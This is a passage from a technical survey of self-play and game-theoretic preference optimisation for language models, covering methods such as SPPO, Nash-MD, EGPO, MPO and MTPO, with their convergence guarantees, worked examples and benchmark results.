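The reward-model baseline in the three-option experiments may show a related problem. It became unstable when the reward model was refitted more often than once every 16 policy updates, which is also when the baseline most resembles self-play. A second policy couldn't have caused this, because the baseline doesn't have one. But circling may not have been the cause either, since a network trained on constantly changing data can be unstable for other reasons.

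In *Magnetic Preference Optimization*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) found the problem in a different kind of game, a very small version of poker called Kuhn poker. The final policies trained with standard deep reinforcement learning methods remained far from equilibrium.

### When the judge is overconfident

*S-SPPO* describes a failure of SPPO unrelated to circling. SPPO treats estimated win rates as exact targets, but its judge, PairRM, often gives extreme probabilities to two responses that mean almost the same thing. Training then makes large changes to the policy just to separate the two.

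The proposed correction shrinks each win rate towards 50%, and shrinks it more when a separate language model measures the two responses as more similar. If a response has a win rate of 90% and a similarity of 0.95 to its competitor, the corrected win rate is $0.5 + 0.05 \times 0.4 = 52\%$. With SPPO's step size of 1,000, the target for the log-ratio falls from 400 to 20. Similarity does not depend on the order of the responses, so the corrected preferences still define a zero-sum game. A second term in the loss keeps the policy's internal representations of the two responses apart.

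The evidence for the failure comes from three rounds of training on Llama-3-8B. MT-Bench scores conversations out of 10, while Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0 report win rates:

| Method and test | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPPO, MT-Bench | 8.01 | 7.97 | 7.93 |
| SPPO, Arena-Hard | 31.0% | 30.1% | 29.8% |
| SPPO, AlpacaEval 2.0 (length-controlled) | 31.7% | 35.2% | 38.8% |
| Corrected version, MT-Bench | 8.03 | 8.21 | 8.22 |
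| Corrected version, Arena-Hard | 30.0% | 30.6% | 31.5% |
| Corrected version, AlpacaEval 2.0 (length-controlled) | 31.3% | 37.1% | 41.0% |

The fall on Arena-Hard, which *S-SPPO* calls a severe collapse, is only 1.2 percentage points, and SPPO's score on AlpacaEval rose in every round. With Mistral-7B, SPPO improved from round to round on all three tests. The correction seems to help. With GPT-4 Turbo as the AlpacaEval judge, the third-round win rate was 44.8% without either change, 46.2% with the corrected targets alone, 45.2% with the representation term alone, and 47.5% with both.

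Self-play could make this kind of failure more likely. As a policy becomes more consistent, its responses to a prompt become more alike, so the judge has to compare responses it can't reliably tell apart. A second policy with a different style might produce easier comparisons.

### Adding a pull towards a reference policy

The standard theory of self-play covers the average policy, which is awkward for language models because of the storage needed to keep past policies. A model with 7 billion parameters takes about 14 gigabytes at 16-bit precision, so keeping the policies from 1,000 rounds would take about 14 terabytes. Much of the later work is therefore on algorithms whose last policy converges, a property known as last-iterate convergence.

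One approach is to solve the regularised game instead, with a KL penalty of strength $\beta$. Hedge's update then becomes

$$\pi_{t+1}(y) \propto \pi_t(y)^{1-\eta\beta}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{\eta\beta}\, \exp\big(\eta\, P(y \succ \pi_t)\big).$$

The first two factors form a geometric mixture of the current policy and the reference, which is a weighted average of their log-probabilities. This mixture pulls the policy back towards the reference in every round, which can offset the outward drift.

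In rock-paper-scissors with an even reference and margins as payoffs, each round multiplies a small distance from equilibrium by about

$$\sqrt{(1-\eta\beta)^2 + \eta^2/3}.$$

With a penalty of $\beta = 0.1$, the distance shrinks by 0.8% per round when the step size is $\eta = 0.1$, but grows by 7% when $\eta = 1$. A penalty therefore makes self-play stable only if the steps are small enough.

**Nash-MD.** Munos and colleagues change the opponent as well. Write $\pi_t^{\mathrm{mix}}$ for the geometric mixture in the update above. Nash-MD starts from this mixture and also plays against it:

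$$\pi_{t+1}(y) \propto \pi_t^{\mathrm{mix}}(y)\, \exp\big(\eta_t\, P(y \succ \pi_t^{\mathrm{mix}})\big).$$

The opponent depends only on the current policy and the reference, so there is no need to store earlier policies. With a step size that falls over time, the distance between the last policy and the equilibrium $\pi^*_\beta$ of the regularised game satisfies

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*_\beta \,\|\, \pi_T) \le \frac{8}{\beta^2 (T+1)}.$$

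The bound reaches 0.08 after 10,000 rounds when $\beta = 0.1$, but takes a million rounds when $\beta = 0.01$. With a constant step size, the policy approaches the equilibrium faster at first but stops a short distance from it.

**INPO and RSPO.** Iterative Nash Policy Optimization (INPO) uses the current policy as the opponent. In *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)*, Zhou, Fazel and Du (2025) describe it as a minor modification of online mirror descent, the family of algorithms that includes the regularised Hedge update. INPO's last policy also converges to the regularised equilibrium at a rate of order $1/T$, but the proof assumes that the policy never moves far from the reference. Zhou and colleagues note that nobody has verified this assumption and that verifying it would not be straightforward. Regularized Self-Play Policy Optimization (RSPO) adds to SPPO's loss a penalty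 for moving away from the reference policy, so it also aims to solve a regularised game.

**What the penalty costs.** A regularised equilibrium gives weaker protection than a minimax winner. No rival $\pi'$ can gain by switching in the regularised game, so in the original game

$$P(\pi' \succ \pi^*_\beta) \le \tfrac12 + \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi' \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

Suppose $\beta = 0.1$ and a rival always gives a response that the reference policy gives 10% of the time. The rival can then win at most 73% of comparisons. If the reference policy gives that response once in a million times, the bound is above 100%, so it doesn't limit the rival's win rate. The reference policy gives most long responses far less often than once in a million times.

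Wang and colleagues object that methods that penalise distance from a reference policy fail to capture true human preferences. Munos and colleagues include the penalty deliberately, partly because developers may want to stay close to a policy they know to be safe. If the judge is unreliable far from the reference policy, the minimax winner under the judge's preferences may be no closer to what people want than the regularised equilibrium.

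### Responding to the next policy

A different remedy addresses the cause of the spiral, which is that each player responds to a position the other is about to leave. Suppose the players in the $xy$ game could respond to each other's next position instead:

$$x' = x - \eta y', \qquad y' = y + \eta x'.$$

Each step would then divide the distance from equilibrium by $\sqrt{1+\eta^2}$ instead of multiplying it by that factor. The players can't take such a step directly, because each one's next position depends on the other's.

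The extragradient method approximates it with a trial step. Both players take an ordinary step, note the payoffs, then return to their starting point and take the real step using those payoffs. In the $xy$ game this multiplies the distance by $\sqrt{1-\eta^2+\eta^4}$, which is less than 1 for any step size between 0 and 1. For rock-paper-scissors with $\eta = 1$, the trial step from 50% rock, 30% scissors and 20% paper is the Hedge update from before. The real step uses the payoffs against that trial policy and leads to 49.5% rock, 22.4% scissors and 28.0% paper. The product of the three probabilities rises from 0.0300 to 0.0311, so the policy has moved closer to the minimax winner.

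Zhou and colleagues combine this with the penalty in EGPO, or Extragradient Preference Optimization. In logarithms, leaving out the normalising constants, the two steps are

$$\log \pi_{t+1/2} = (1-\eta\beta)\log \pi_t + \eta\beta \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}} + \eta\, P(\cdot \succ \pi_t),$$

$$\log \pi_{t+1} = (1-\eta\beta)\log \pi_t + \eta\beta \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}} + \eta\, P(\cdot \succ \pi_{t+1/2}).$$

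With exact updates, the KL divergence from the regularised equilibrium is multiplied by $1-\eta\beta$ each round. This geometric rate, which optimisation papers call linear, is eventually much faster than $1/T$. Random errors of variance $\sigma^2$ in the estimated win rates don't change the rate, but the guarantee then only brings the divergence down to order $\sigma^2/\beta$, so a weaker penalty (smaller $\beta$) makes the method more sensitive to noise.

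However, the proof requires a step size of $\eta \le 1/(\beta + 2n + 1)$, where $n$ is the number of possible responses. With $\beta = 0.1$, a hundredfold reduction in the starting distance is guaranteed only after about 970 rounds for 10 responses and about 92,000 for 1,000 responses. For a language model, $n is so large that the guaranteed rate is too slow to be useful in practice. Nash-MD's bound is slower but does not depend on $n$ in this way.

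Optimistic methods replace the trial step with a prediction that payoffs will keep changing in the same direction. They update with $2u_t - u_{t-1}$ instead of the current payoffs $u_t$. In the $xy$ game with $\eta = 0.1$, this shrinks the distance by about 0.5% per step, almost the same as the extragradient method, but evaluates the payoffs once per update instead of twice.

Swamy and colleagues note that SPO's last policy would converge if it used optimistic mirror descent as its learning algorithm. They did not use it in their experiments, and they leave last-iterate convergence from single comparisons to future work. An existing algorithm covers that case, but at a slower rate. Zhou and colleagues point out that one optimistic method with a geometric convergence rate is intractable for a neural network, because it treats each response's probability as a separate parameter and has to adjust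 the probabilities after every step so that they still add up to one.

### Returning to the original game

The penalty can help to reach the original minimax winner if the reference policy changes during training. Magnetic preference optimisation (MPO), from Wang and colleagues, calls the reference a magnet. Its update balances three terms:

$$\pi_{k+1} = \arg\max_{\pi}\; P(\pi \succ \pi_k) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) - \frac{1}{\eta}\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_k).$$

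Once the policy reaches the equilibrium of this regularised game, it becomes the new magnet, and the process repeats. Wang and colleagues prove that each new equilibrium is closer than the last to a minimax winner of the original game, and that the sequence converges to such a winner.

In the earlier example with two responses, raters prefer the first 70% of the time. The minimax winner always gives the first response, but the regularised equilibrium with $\beta = 1$ gives it only 55% of the time. Each time the latest equilibrium becomes the new magnet, the next game adds another 0.2 to the log-ratio between the responses. The first response's share rises to 88% after 10 games and 99% after 25.

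Renewal also works when preferences form a cycle. The equilibrium of each new game is the policy Hedge would produce from the old magnet, with a step size of $1/\beta$, if it could respond to the next policy instead of the current one. In rock-paper-scissors, with margins as payoffs, each renewal therefore moves the policy towards the even mixture. Near that mixture, each renewal divides the policy's distance from it by about 1.15 when $\beta = 1$ and by about 5.9 when $\beta = 0.1$.

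A weaker penalty requires fewer renewals but makes each game slower to solve. Each round of MPO multiplies the distance from a regularised equilibrium by $1/(1+\eta\beta)$, and the theorem limits $\eta$ to at most $\beta/L^2$, where $L$ measures how sharply payoffs respond to a change in policy. With $L = 1$ and the largest allowed $\eta$, halving the distance takes one round if $\beta = 1$ and about 70 rounds if $\beta = 0.1$. This geometric rate applies to each regularised game, but the theorem for the original game gives no rate.

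COMAL, another method, uses the same idea: it solves a regularised game, replaces the reference with the solution and repeats.

EGPO approximately solves the original game with a single, very weak penalty. For $n$ responses and a target duality gap of $\varepsilon$, Zhou and colleagues set $\beta = \varepsilon/(4\log n)$ and start from a uniform reference policy. The regularised equilibrium is then close enough to a minimax winner, and the last policy reaches the target after a number of rounds roughly proportional to $1/(\eta\varepsilon)$. This result assumes exact updates and a uniform reference policy, but a language model's reference policy is far from uniform.

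The comparison of guarantees below comes mostly from a table by Zhou and colleagues. All the guarantees assume that the algorithm can set the probability of each response separately.

| Method | Regularised game | Original game |
|---|---|---|
| SPO, SPPO | none | average policy, order $1/\varepsilon^2$ rounds |
| ONPO, an optimistic method | none | average policy, order $1/\varepsilon$ rounds |
| Nash-MD | last policy, order $1/T$ | none |
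| INPO | last policy, order $1/T$, if it stays near the reference | none |
| MPO | last policy, geometric rate | last policy, no rate |
| EGPO | last policy, geometric rate | last policy, order $1/\varepsilon$ rounds |

### From tables of probabilities to neural networks

In small simulated games, the algorithms behave much as the theory predicts. Zhou and colleagues found that EGPO's duality gap fell at a geometric rate, while Nash-MD's levelled off at a higher value. EGPO's advantage was greatest at $\beta = 0.01$, the weakest penalty they tested. With stronger penalties, ordinary mirror descent did about as well as EGPO. This fits the rock-paper-scissors calculation, in which a strong enough penalty stops the circling without a trial step.

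Neural networks can only approximate these updates. Nash-MD's practical version samples one response from the policy and one from the mixture, and uses the preference model's verdict as the reward for a policy gradient. Munos and colleagues tested it on summarising Reddit posts, with the language model PaLM 2 Large as the evaluator. They varied the reference policy's weight in the opponent, from pure self-play at 0 to a fixed opponent at 1:

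| Weight on the reference | Win rate against RLHF baseline | Win rate against self-play |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (self-play) | 48.9% | 50.0% |
| 0.125 | 59.8% | 59.2% |
| 0.25 | 51.9% | 50.4% |
| 0.375 | 56.1% | 54.5% |
| 0.5 | 50.1% | 49.9% |
| 0.625 | 43.6% | 45.1% |
| 0.75 | 28.4% | 31.0% |
| 1 (fixed opponent) | 14.8% | 21.1% |

A small weight on the reference seems to help, but a large one clearly hurts. The drop at 0.25 suggests that some of the differences between the smaller weights are noise. Munos and colleagues say they did not intend the experiment to show that one method is superior, since they did not tune the methods and the RLHF baseline used a different kind of judge. The win rates also do not show whether any of the policies had converged.

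The same experiment also tested Nash-EMA, a substitute for the average policy that keeps a running average of the network's weights, so it needs only one extra model instead of one for every round. The averaged model won 48% of comparisons with the final model when the average moved faster and 66% when it moved more slowly. Averaging weights is not the same as mixing policies, and no theorem guarantees that it approaches a minimax winner.

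Zhou and colleagues compared several of the methods on Gemma-2-2B, a small language model, using prompts from a safety dataset. Another copy of Gemma, which they had trained on public preference data, was both the judge during training and the final evaluator. For each method they trained for 10 epochs (passes over the prompts) and kept the two checkpoints with the highest win rates against the starting model. The last column averages the four pairings of checkpoints:

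| Method | Win rates against the starting model | EGPO's average win rate against it |
|---|---|---|
| EGPO | 76.9%, 77.4% | – |
| Nash-MD, regression version | 72.8%, 72.9% | 55% |
| Mirror descent (online IPO) | 72.8%, 71.8% | 57% |
| MPO | 71.9%, 70.2% | 52% |
| Nash-MD, policy-gradient version | 55.2%, 55.1% | 74% |

MPO beat the regression version of Nash-MD in direct comparisons but did slightly worse than it against the starting model. MPO beats Nash-MD and both beat the starting model, so the three have a consistent order and don't form a cycle, although Zhou and colleagues call this behaviour non-transitive.

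EGPO did best, but its win rate against the starting model was only about 5 percentage points higher than mirror descent's. The two versions of Nash-MD differed by almost 18 points, even though they share the same theory. The policy-gradient version came from a public library and the regression version from the researchers' own code, so implementation seems to have mattered more here than the convergence guarantee.

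EGPO's implementation also departs from its theory. The loss requires pairs of responses drawn uniformly from all possible responses, most of which would be gibberish. Zhou and colleagues instead sampled from the current policy at a high temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more common, and allowed only the 10 most likely tokens at each step. In MPO's theorem, the policy plays against its current opponent, but the practical objective compares the policy's responses with those of the magnet.

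This comparison also did not test last-iterate convergence, because it used each method's two best checkpoints, much as SPO returns the policy that performs best on validation data. EGPO's best two came from epochs 5 and 8, and mirror descent's from epochs 6 and 8. Only the regression version of Nash-MD had its final checkpoint among its best two.

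## What the guarantees for non-Markovian preferences cover

The convergence results so far treat each response or trajectory as a single option whose probability the algorithm can set directly. But a robot or a language model produces its output one step at a time, and training can only change the probability of each action at each step. Swamy and colleagues extend their guarantee to this setting, for any preference between complete trajectories, including cyclic and non-Markovian ones. However, the guarantee only bounds the number of rounds an idealised algorithm needs, not the number of trajectories or comparisons.

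### A learner at every history

A history $\phi$ is everything that has happened in an episode so far: the earlier states and actions, and the current state. Suppose episodes last $H$ steps and each step offers $|A|$ actions. Corollary 2.6 of Swamy and colleagues states that, with a suitable step size, the average policy after $T$ rounds is a minimax winner up to an error of

$$8H\sqrt{\frac{\log|A|}{T}}.$$

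In each round, the algorithm scores every trajectory $\xi$ by its average margin $r_t(\xi)$ against the current policy. It then works out what each action is worth after each history:

$$Q_t(\phi, a) = \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim \pi_t}\big[r_t(\xi) \mid \phi,\, a\big].$$

This is the expected score if the policy has reached $\phi$, takes action $a$ and then continues as usual. A separate copy of Hedge runs at each history and uses these values as payoffs. One copy per state would not be enough, because the value of serving lasagne on Thursday depends on the menu since Monday.

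The proof has to show that many small learners, each with low regret, add up to one policy with low regret. Compare the current policy $\pi_t$ with a fixed rival $\pi$, and write $J_t$ for a policy's expected score in round $t$. Start with an episode in which $\pi_t$ makes every choice. Then let $\pi$ take the first step, then the first two, and so on until it takes them all. Each replacement changes the expected score by one term of the sum

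$$J_t(\pi) - J_t(\pi_t) = \sum_{h=1}^{H} \mathbb{E}_{\phi_h \sim \pi}\big[Q_t(\phi_h, \pi) - Q_t(\phi_h, \pi_t)\big],$$

where $Q_t(\phi, \pi)$ is the average value of the actions that $\pi$ chooses at $\phi$. This identity is known as the performance difference lemma.

The histories in the sum come from the rival, which stays the same in every round, so each history keeps the same weight. Summing over rounds therefore gives, at each step, a weighted average of the individual learners' regrets. Hedge keeps each learner's regret below $4\sqrt{T\log|A|}$, so the total over $H$ steps is at most $4H\sqrt{T\log|A|}$. The bound in the theorem for a single self-play learner is twice this total divided by $T$, which is $8H\sqrt{\log|A|/T}$.

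With ten actions, reaching an error of 0.1 takes about 1.5 million rounds when episodes last 10 steps and about 15 billion when they last 1,000. At that error, no other policy wins more than 52.5% of comparisons against the average policy. A tighter standard bound for Hedge would divide both figures by eight, but the number of rounds would still grow with the square of the episode length.

### What the bound leaves out

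The number of histories does not appear in the bound, because the learners run in parallel and an extra learner adds no rounds, though it does take more memory and computation. Even with only one state, ten actions over ten steps give about 1.1 billion histories at which the policy has to choose, and the algorithm updates the policy at every one in each of its 1.5 million rounds. With 1,000 steps, the number of histories has 1,000 digits.

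The bound also assumes exact action values, which are averages over every way the episode could continue and every trajectory the opponent could produce. In practice, a learner sees a few trajectories per round and learns nothing directly about histories outside those trajectories. The earlier result for one comparison per round does not solve this problem, because its error grows with the number of policies.

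Kausik, Mutti and colleagues (2024), in *A Theoretical Framework for Partially-Observed Reward States in RLHF*, show how large the gap can be using the example of an agent that has to open a combination lock. The lock has $H$ digits with $A$ options for each, and the agent gets feedback only at the end of each attempt. They prove that any algorithm's regret over $T$ attempts is at least of order $\sqrt{A^H T}$. Ignoring constants, a ten-digit lock with ten options per digit would take about a trillion attempts to bring average regret down to 0.1. Comparing two attempts instead of scoring one hardly helps, since the comparison is uninformative unless one of them opens the lock.

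Swamy and colleagues' bound for a problem of this size is 1.5 million rounds. The two results are consistent because the idealised algorithm uses exact action values, which include the value of the last correct digit after nine correct ones. Random attempts get the first nine digits right once in a billion tries, but the idealised algorithm has that value from the first round and can work backwards from it.

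A neural network adds another source of error because it uses the same weights for every history. An update that improves the policy after one history can therefore make it worse after another. The proof requires learners that do not interfere with each other. In practice, Swamy and colleagues use PPO and SAC, which only approximate such learners.

### Why a policy may need memory

Swamy and colleagues define the game with policies that depend only on the current state, but the proof of the corollary uses policies that can depend on the whole history. A small example shows why this difference matters.

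Suppose a task has one state and two steps, and the policy goes left (L) or right (R) at each step. LL beats LR, LR beats RR, RR beats LL, and RL loses to all three. The minimax winner plays each of LL, LR and RR a third of the time. A policy with memory can do this by going left at the first step two thirds of the time. After going left, it goes left or right with equal probability, and after going right, it always goes right again.

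A policy without memory may know which step it is on, but not what it did before. To match the minimax winner at each step, it would go left two thirds of the time at the first step and one third of the time at the second. The two choices are then independent:

| | LL | LR | RR | RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **With memory** | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| **Without memory** | 2/9 | 4/9 | 2/9 | 1/9 |

The policy without memory now plays RL one time in nine. If the better trajectory always wins, a rival that always plays LL beats this policy two thirds of the time. The best policy without memory goes left 55% of the time at the first step and 38% at the second, and its strongest rival still beats it 62% of the time.

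A random choice at the start of the episode can substitute for memory. A policy could pick one of the three good plans at random and follow it to the end, without a record of its first move. SPO's average policy likewise picks one of the policies from all the rounds at random and follows it for the whole episode. Swamy and colleagues say that such a mixture can always be replaced by a single policy of the same quality. This is true if the single policy has memory, but a policy without memory loses the link between earlier and later moves. The practical version of SPO returns a single policy that uses only the current state, so it has this limit.

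Memory can also matter when preferences contain no cycle. Kausik and colleagues prove that an algorithm restricted to policies without memory can have regret that grows in proportion to the number of episodes, which means it never gets close to the best policy. Suppose a robot sees a red or green light and, after the light goes out, has to turn left for red and right for green. If the two colours are equally common, a robot without memory turns the correct way half the time, however long it trains.

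### Dividing one reward among many steps

Swamy and colleagues prove in Lemma 2.7 that SPO can split a trajectory's reward evenly over its steps without changing which policies are best. Each of the $H$ steps in a trajectory with reward $r(\xi)$ gets $r(\xi)/H$, so the step rewards add up to $r(\xi)$ and every policy keeps the same expected total.

The lemma does not show that an algorithm will find the best policy. SAC relies on a critic, a network that uses the current state and action to predict future reward. It trains the critic to match the reward for the current step plus the critic's own prediction for the next step. This works when the next state contains everything relevant about the past, which it does not if the reward depends on the whole trajectory.

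Suppose an episode has two steps and only the first action matters. L makes the trajectory worth 1, and R makes it worth 0. This value is split evenly between the steps, so each step gets a reward of ½ after L and 0 after R. If the second state looks the same after either action, the critic predicts the average reward there, which is ¼ if the policy chooses evenly. The critic then values L at ½ + ¼ = ¾ and R at 0 + ¼ = ¼, so the gap is half of what it should be. In an episode of 1,000 steps, it would be a thousandth of the true size. A less useful action could then get a higher value only because its effects remain visible in later states.

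Swamy and colleagues warn that the even split can cause problems for critics that see only the state, but they found that it made training significantly faster. A simulated robot's position and speed usually contain some information about its earlier actions, which may be why the problem was not worse.

### Earning early and slowing down

In Swamy and colleagues' test of non-Markovian preferences, the preferred behaviour earns high reward over the whole episode but no more than $r_{\max}$ in the last quarter. A robot that earns reward at a steady pace can collect at most $4r_{\max}$ in total without exceeding this cap. To collect more, it has to earn quickly at first and then slow down.

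SPO consistently passed the $4r_{\max}$ threshold, while the policies trained with a reward model often struggled to. The task is hard because the policies saw only the current state. To slow down at the right time, a policy needs something in that state that shows how far the episode has gone, such as a posture the robot reaches only late in the episode.

The result is encouraging, but the corollary does not explain it, since the experiment used a memoryless policy, a neural network and estimated values. The comparison also favoured SPO, because its rival's reward model scored each step from only the current state and action, and a sum of such scores cannot express a cap on one part of the episode. A reward model that also received the step number and the reward earned so far in the last quarter could express this cap. The preferences in this test contain no cycle, so the experiment shows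 a weakness of Markovian reward models, but not of scores in general.

### Text contains its own history

The restriction to the current state does not limit a language model that writes one response, because the state includes the whole history: the prompt and every token generated so far. In the example with L and R, a language model could make its second token depend on its first and produce the minimax winner exactly. A critic given the same text also has all the information it needs.

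This stops being true if the state omits something that a rater would consider. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (Lang, Calandriello and colleagues, 2024) describes agents that call external tools and keep only a summary of the results in their state. If the summary omits such information, the agent is in the same position as a policy without memory.

Credit assignment remains hard even with the full text. One comparison of two 500-token responses provides at most one bit of information, and it doesn't show which sentence made the difference. The critic also rarely receives the same opening twice, so it has to estimate the value of a partial response from similar ones.

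Treating the whole response as one action, as SPPO and similar methods do, avoids the problem in theory. There are $|A|^H$ possible responses, and the logarithm of this number is $H\log|A|$, so the bound on Hedge's error is $8\sqrt{H\log|A|/T}$. This is smaller than the bound for separate tokens by a factor of $\sqrt{H}$. For 100 tokens and a vocabulary of 32,000, a bound of 0.1 would take about 6.6 million rounds instead of 664 million, but SPPO's experiments ran for only three. In practice, the network still has to learn which features the better responses share.

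### Conversations with several turns

A conversation cannot be treated as one long response, because the model does not control what the user says between its turns. Lang and colleagues adapt self-play to this case with Multi-turn Preference Optimization (MTPO), in which the judge compares two complete conversations that began with the same prompt. They argue that a judge who sees only one turn will often prefer the wrong response. A direct answer usually looks better than a clarifying question, but the question may be better if the chatbot lacks information, and only the rest of the conversation will show this.

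MTPO values each reply by how often the resulting conversation would be preferred to one from the current policy. The opposing conversation starts from the first turn rather than from the point of the reply, because a reply should lead to a conversation that also does well against ones that took a different course from the start. SPO's action values have the same property, since they also compare complete trajectories.

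MTPO adds a KL penalty of strength $\beta$, which is what allows a guarantee for the last policy. After $t$ rounds, the KL divergence from the regularised equilibrium, measured over complete conversations, is at most

$$\frac{32\,H B^2}{\beta^2 (t+1)}, \qquad B \le \max\Big\{4\beta H \log\frac{1}{\mu_{\min}},\; 1\Big\},$$

where $\mu_{\min}$ is the smallest non-zero probability that the reference policy gives to any action. When the first term in the maximum is the larger one, $\beta$ cancels and the bound grows with $H^3$. For ten turns, $\beta = 0.1$ and a reference policy that gives every possible reply at least a 1% chance, bringing the divergence down to 0.1 would take about 109 million rounds. Real replies are much less likely than 1%, which makes the bound larger still. Like Swamy and colleagues' corollary, the theorem assumes exact values in every state.

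In the experiments, one model played a teacher and another a student, and Gemini Ultra compared the conversations. With 770 million parameters, a variant of MTPO that plays against a mixture of its current policy and the reference policy, as Nash-MD does, won 71% of comparisons with a reward-model method that also learned from complete conversations. With 3 billion parameters, it won 86%. The reward-model method won 55% of comparisons with a version trained on judgements of single turns at the smaller size, and 82% at the larger.

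In *Multi-Step Alignment as Markov Games*, Wu, Viano and colleagues (2025) instead have the judge compare the two conversations after every turn, and they define each player's payoff as the sum of its win probabilities. They argue that this shows the model which steps were right and gives credit for good early turns. The framework still allows cyclic preferences, but if a poor early turn makes an excellent ending possible, the sum counts the early losses as well as the final win.

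Their basic algorithm needs on the order of $H^4/\varepsilon^2$ updates to reach an error of $\varepsilon$, compared with $H^2/\varepsilon^2$ for SPO. The difference arises because their payoff can be as large as $H$. If their error is measured as a share of $H$, both numbers of updates grow as $H^2$.

An optimistic version, called OMPO, uses the same kind of prediction as the optimistic methods in the previous section. It works with the probability of reaching each state and taking each action there, rather than with the policy directly. Its bound is

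$$\frac{10\,H\log(1/d_{\min})}{\eta\,\varepsilon},$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $d_{\min}$ is the smallest of these probabilities under the reference policy. For text, $d_{\min}$ shrinks exponentially with length, so its logarithm adds another factor of $H$. The improvement is still large. With ten steps, ten equally likely actions and an error of 0.1, the basic algorithm's bound is about 37 million updates, and OMPO's is about 33,000 with the largest step size that the theorem allows for a KL-based update. In simulated grid worlds where Wu, Viano and colleagues could compute every value exactly, OMPO came close to equilibrium after 100 updates, and the basic algorithm needed 2,000.

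The language-model version simplifies the method. It judges each reply by the preference at that turn alone, ignoring later turns, and compares replies only when they follow the same conversation history. On MT-Bench-101, a test of multi-turn conversation, OMPO raised Mistral-7B's average score from 6.22 to 6.78 out of 10, while SPPO raised it to 6.58. Estimating values from the rest of the conversation helped slightly in the first two rounds of training but made little difference by the end.

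These results do not settle whether to judge single turns or complete conversations, because each method did better when the evaluation matched its training signal. Training on complete conversations did better when the judge compared complete conversations, and training on feedback at each turn did better when the judge scored each turn.

### How many episodes it takes

Other researchers ask how many episodes a learner needs when it doesn't know the values in advance. Most simplify the problem by assuming that an unknown reward explains the preferences, which rules out cycles.

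Kausik and colleagues keep the reward non-Markovian. In their model, the rater has internal states, such as growing frustration with a text, that the learner never observes. Treating the full history as the state would handle this, but the amount of data needed would be exponential in the episode length. Their algorithms instead use the fact that the environment is often still Markovian. For example, how a robot moves next depends on its current position, even if the rater's opinion depends on everything the robot has done. The data needed to learn the environment then grows only polynomially. The data needed to learn the reward depends on how complicated the rater's opinions can be, and for the combination lock it is still exponential.

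More frequent feedback can avoid that exponential number of tries. If the lock clicks after each correct digit, a person can find ten digits in at most 100 tries, rather than up to 10 billion when the only feedback is whether the lock opens. This is a reason to judge intermediate steps, at least when a correct step can be recognised immediately.

Kausik and colleagues also point out a problem with learning from comparisons. An algorithm designed for rewards could treat the pair of policies as one large policy and the result of the comparison as its reward. It would then learn to pair a good policy with a terrible one, because that gives the most one-sided result. They instead choose both policies from those that might still be the best, and among these pick the pair whose comparison is most uncertain. SPO avoids the problem because both trajectories come from the same policy.

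*Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) assumes that each step has a reward based on the current state and action, but that the learner sees only a noisy total of these rewards. Its algorithm needs on the order of $C H^3/\varepsilon^2$ episodes, ignoring factors for the complexity of the functions it fits. $C$ measures how hard it is for one set of data to cover every situation that any policy might reach. The same rate holds when the learner sees only comparisons, if they follow the Bradley-Terry model.

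This result concerns trajectory-level feedback on Markovian rewards. One could apply it to non-Markovian rewards by treating the full history as the state, but $C$ can then be as large as the number of possible action sequences. With ten actions and ten steps, there are 10 billion such sequences.

Chen, Jia and colleagues also find that fitting a reward model first and then using it to explore can fail. An error in the reward model can keep the policy away from the episodes that would correct it, and in the worst case no amount of data is enough. Their algorithm avoids this by fitting the rewards and the action values together. Even so, learning from only the total reward of each episode can take far more episodes than learning from the reward at each step. They construct a two-step problem with $d$ unknown parameters in which learning from totals takes exponentially many episodes in $d$,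 while learning from the reward at each step takes about $d^2/\varepsilon^2$.

In *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, Ren (2026) proves an error bound of order $H^2\sqrt{C/n}$ for a fixed dataset of $n$ trajectories with one label each, where $C$ now measures how well the data cover the best policy. A matching lower bound shows that no method can do better in general. If episodes are twice as long, keeping the same error takes 16 times as many trajectories.

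Ren also considers trajectories whose value is a nonlinear function of hidden rewards at each step, which is closer to the dinner menu and the capped last quarter. Learning is then efficient only under further conditions, which limit how much information about individual steps is lost when they are combined into one outcome. Without these conditions, the lack of feedback on each step can be a fundamental barrier to efficient learning.

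*From Dueling Bandits to Episodic MDPs* (2025) allows cyclic preferences and measures regret over episodes, but its feedback compares actions within a state rather than whole trajectories. It also seeks the actions with the best average record against the alternatives (Borda winners) rather than a minimax winner. Regret over $T$ episodes is at least of order $T^{2/3}$, so halving the average regret per episode takes eight times as many episodes instead of the usual four. *Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback* (2025) and *Learning Kernel-Based MDPs from Episodic Preferential Feedback* (2026) use comparisons of whole trajectories, but both measure success by an underlying reward.

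| Work | Feedback | Cycles allowed | What the guarantee counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swamy and colleagues | whole trajectories | yes | rounds with exact values |
| Lang and colleagues | complete conversations | yes | rounds with exact values |
| Wu, Viano and colleagues | every step | yes | updates with exact values |
| *From Dueling Bandits to Episodic MDPs* | actions in each state | yes | episodes |
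| Kausik and colleagues | trajectories, with or without intermediate steps | no | episodes |
| Chen, Jia and colleagues | one label or comparison per episode | no | episodes |
| Ren | one label per trajectory | no | recorded trajectories |

None of the guarantees in the table covers a learner that must estimate its values from comparisons of whole trajectories when those comparisons may contain cycles. The earlier reduction by Wang, Liu and Jin covers this case but does not bound its computing time.

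## Where the gains on language models come from

Self-play methods have raised language models' benchmark scores by more than 10 points in three rounds of training. These methods change several things at once, so it is unclear whether solving the preference game contributed to the gains. The policy trains on fresh samples of its own output, which a judge ranks, and in DNO it also learns from a stronger model's answers. A method based on ordinary reward scores could do all of this too.

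### SPPO's results

The experiments in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* started from Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2. Wu and colleagues took the prompts from the public UltraFeedback dataset and used a third of them in each round. PairRM, a model trained on human preference datasets, ranked the responses. The training used no answers or ratings from GPT-4.

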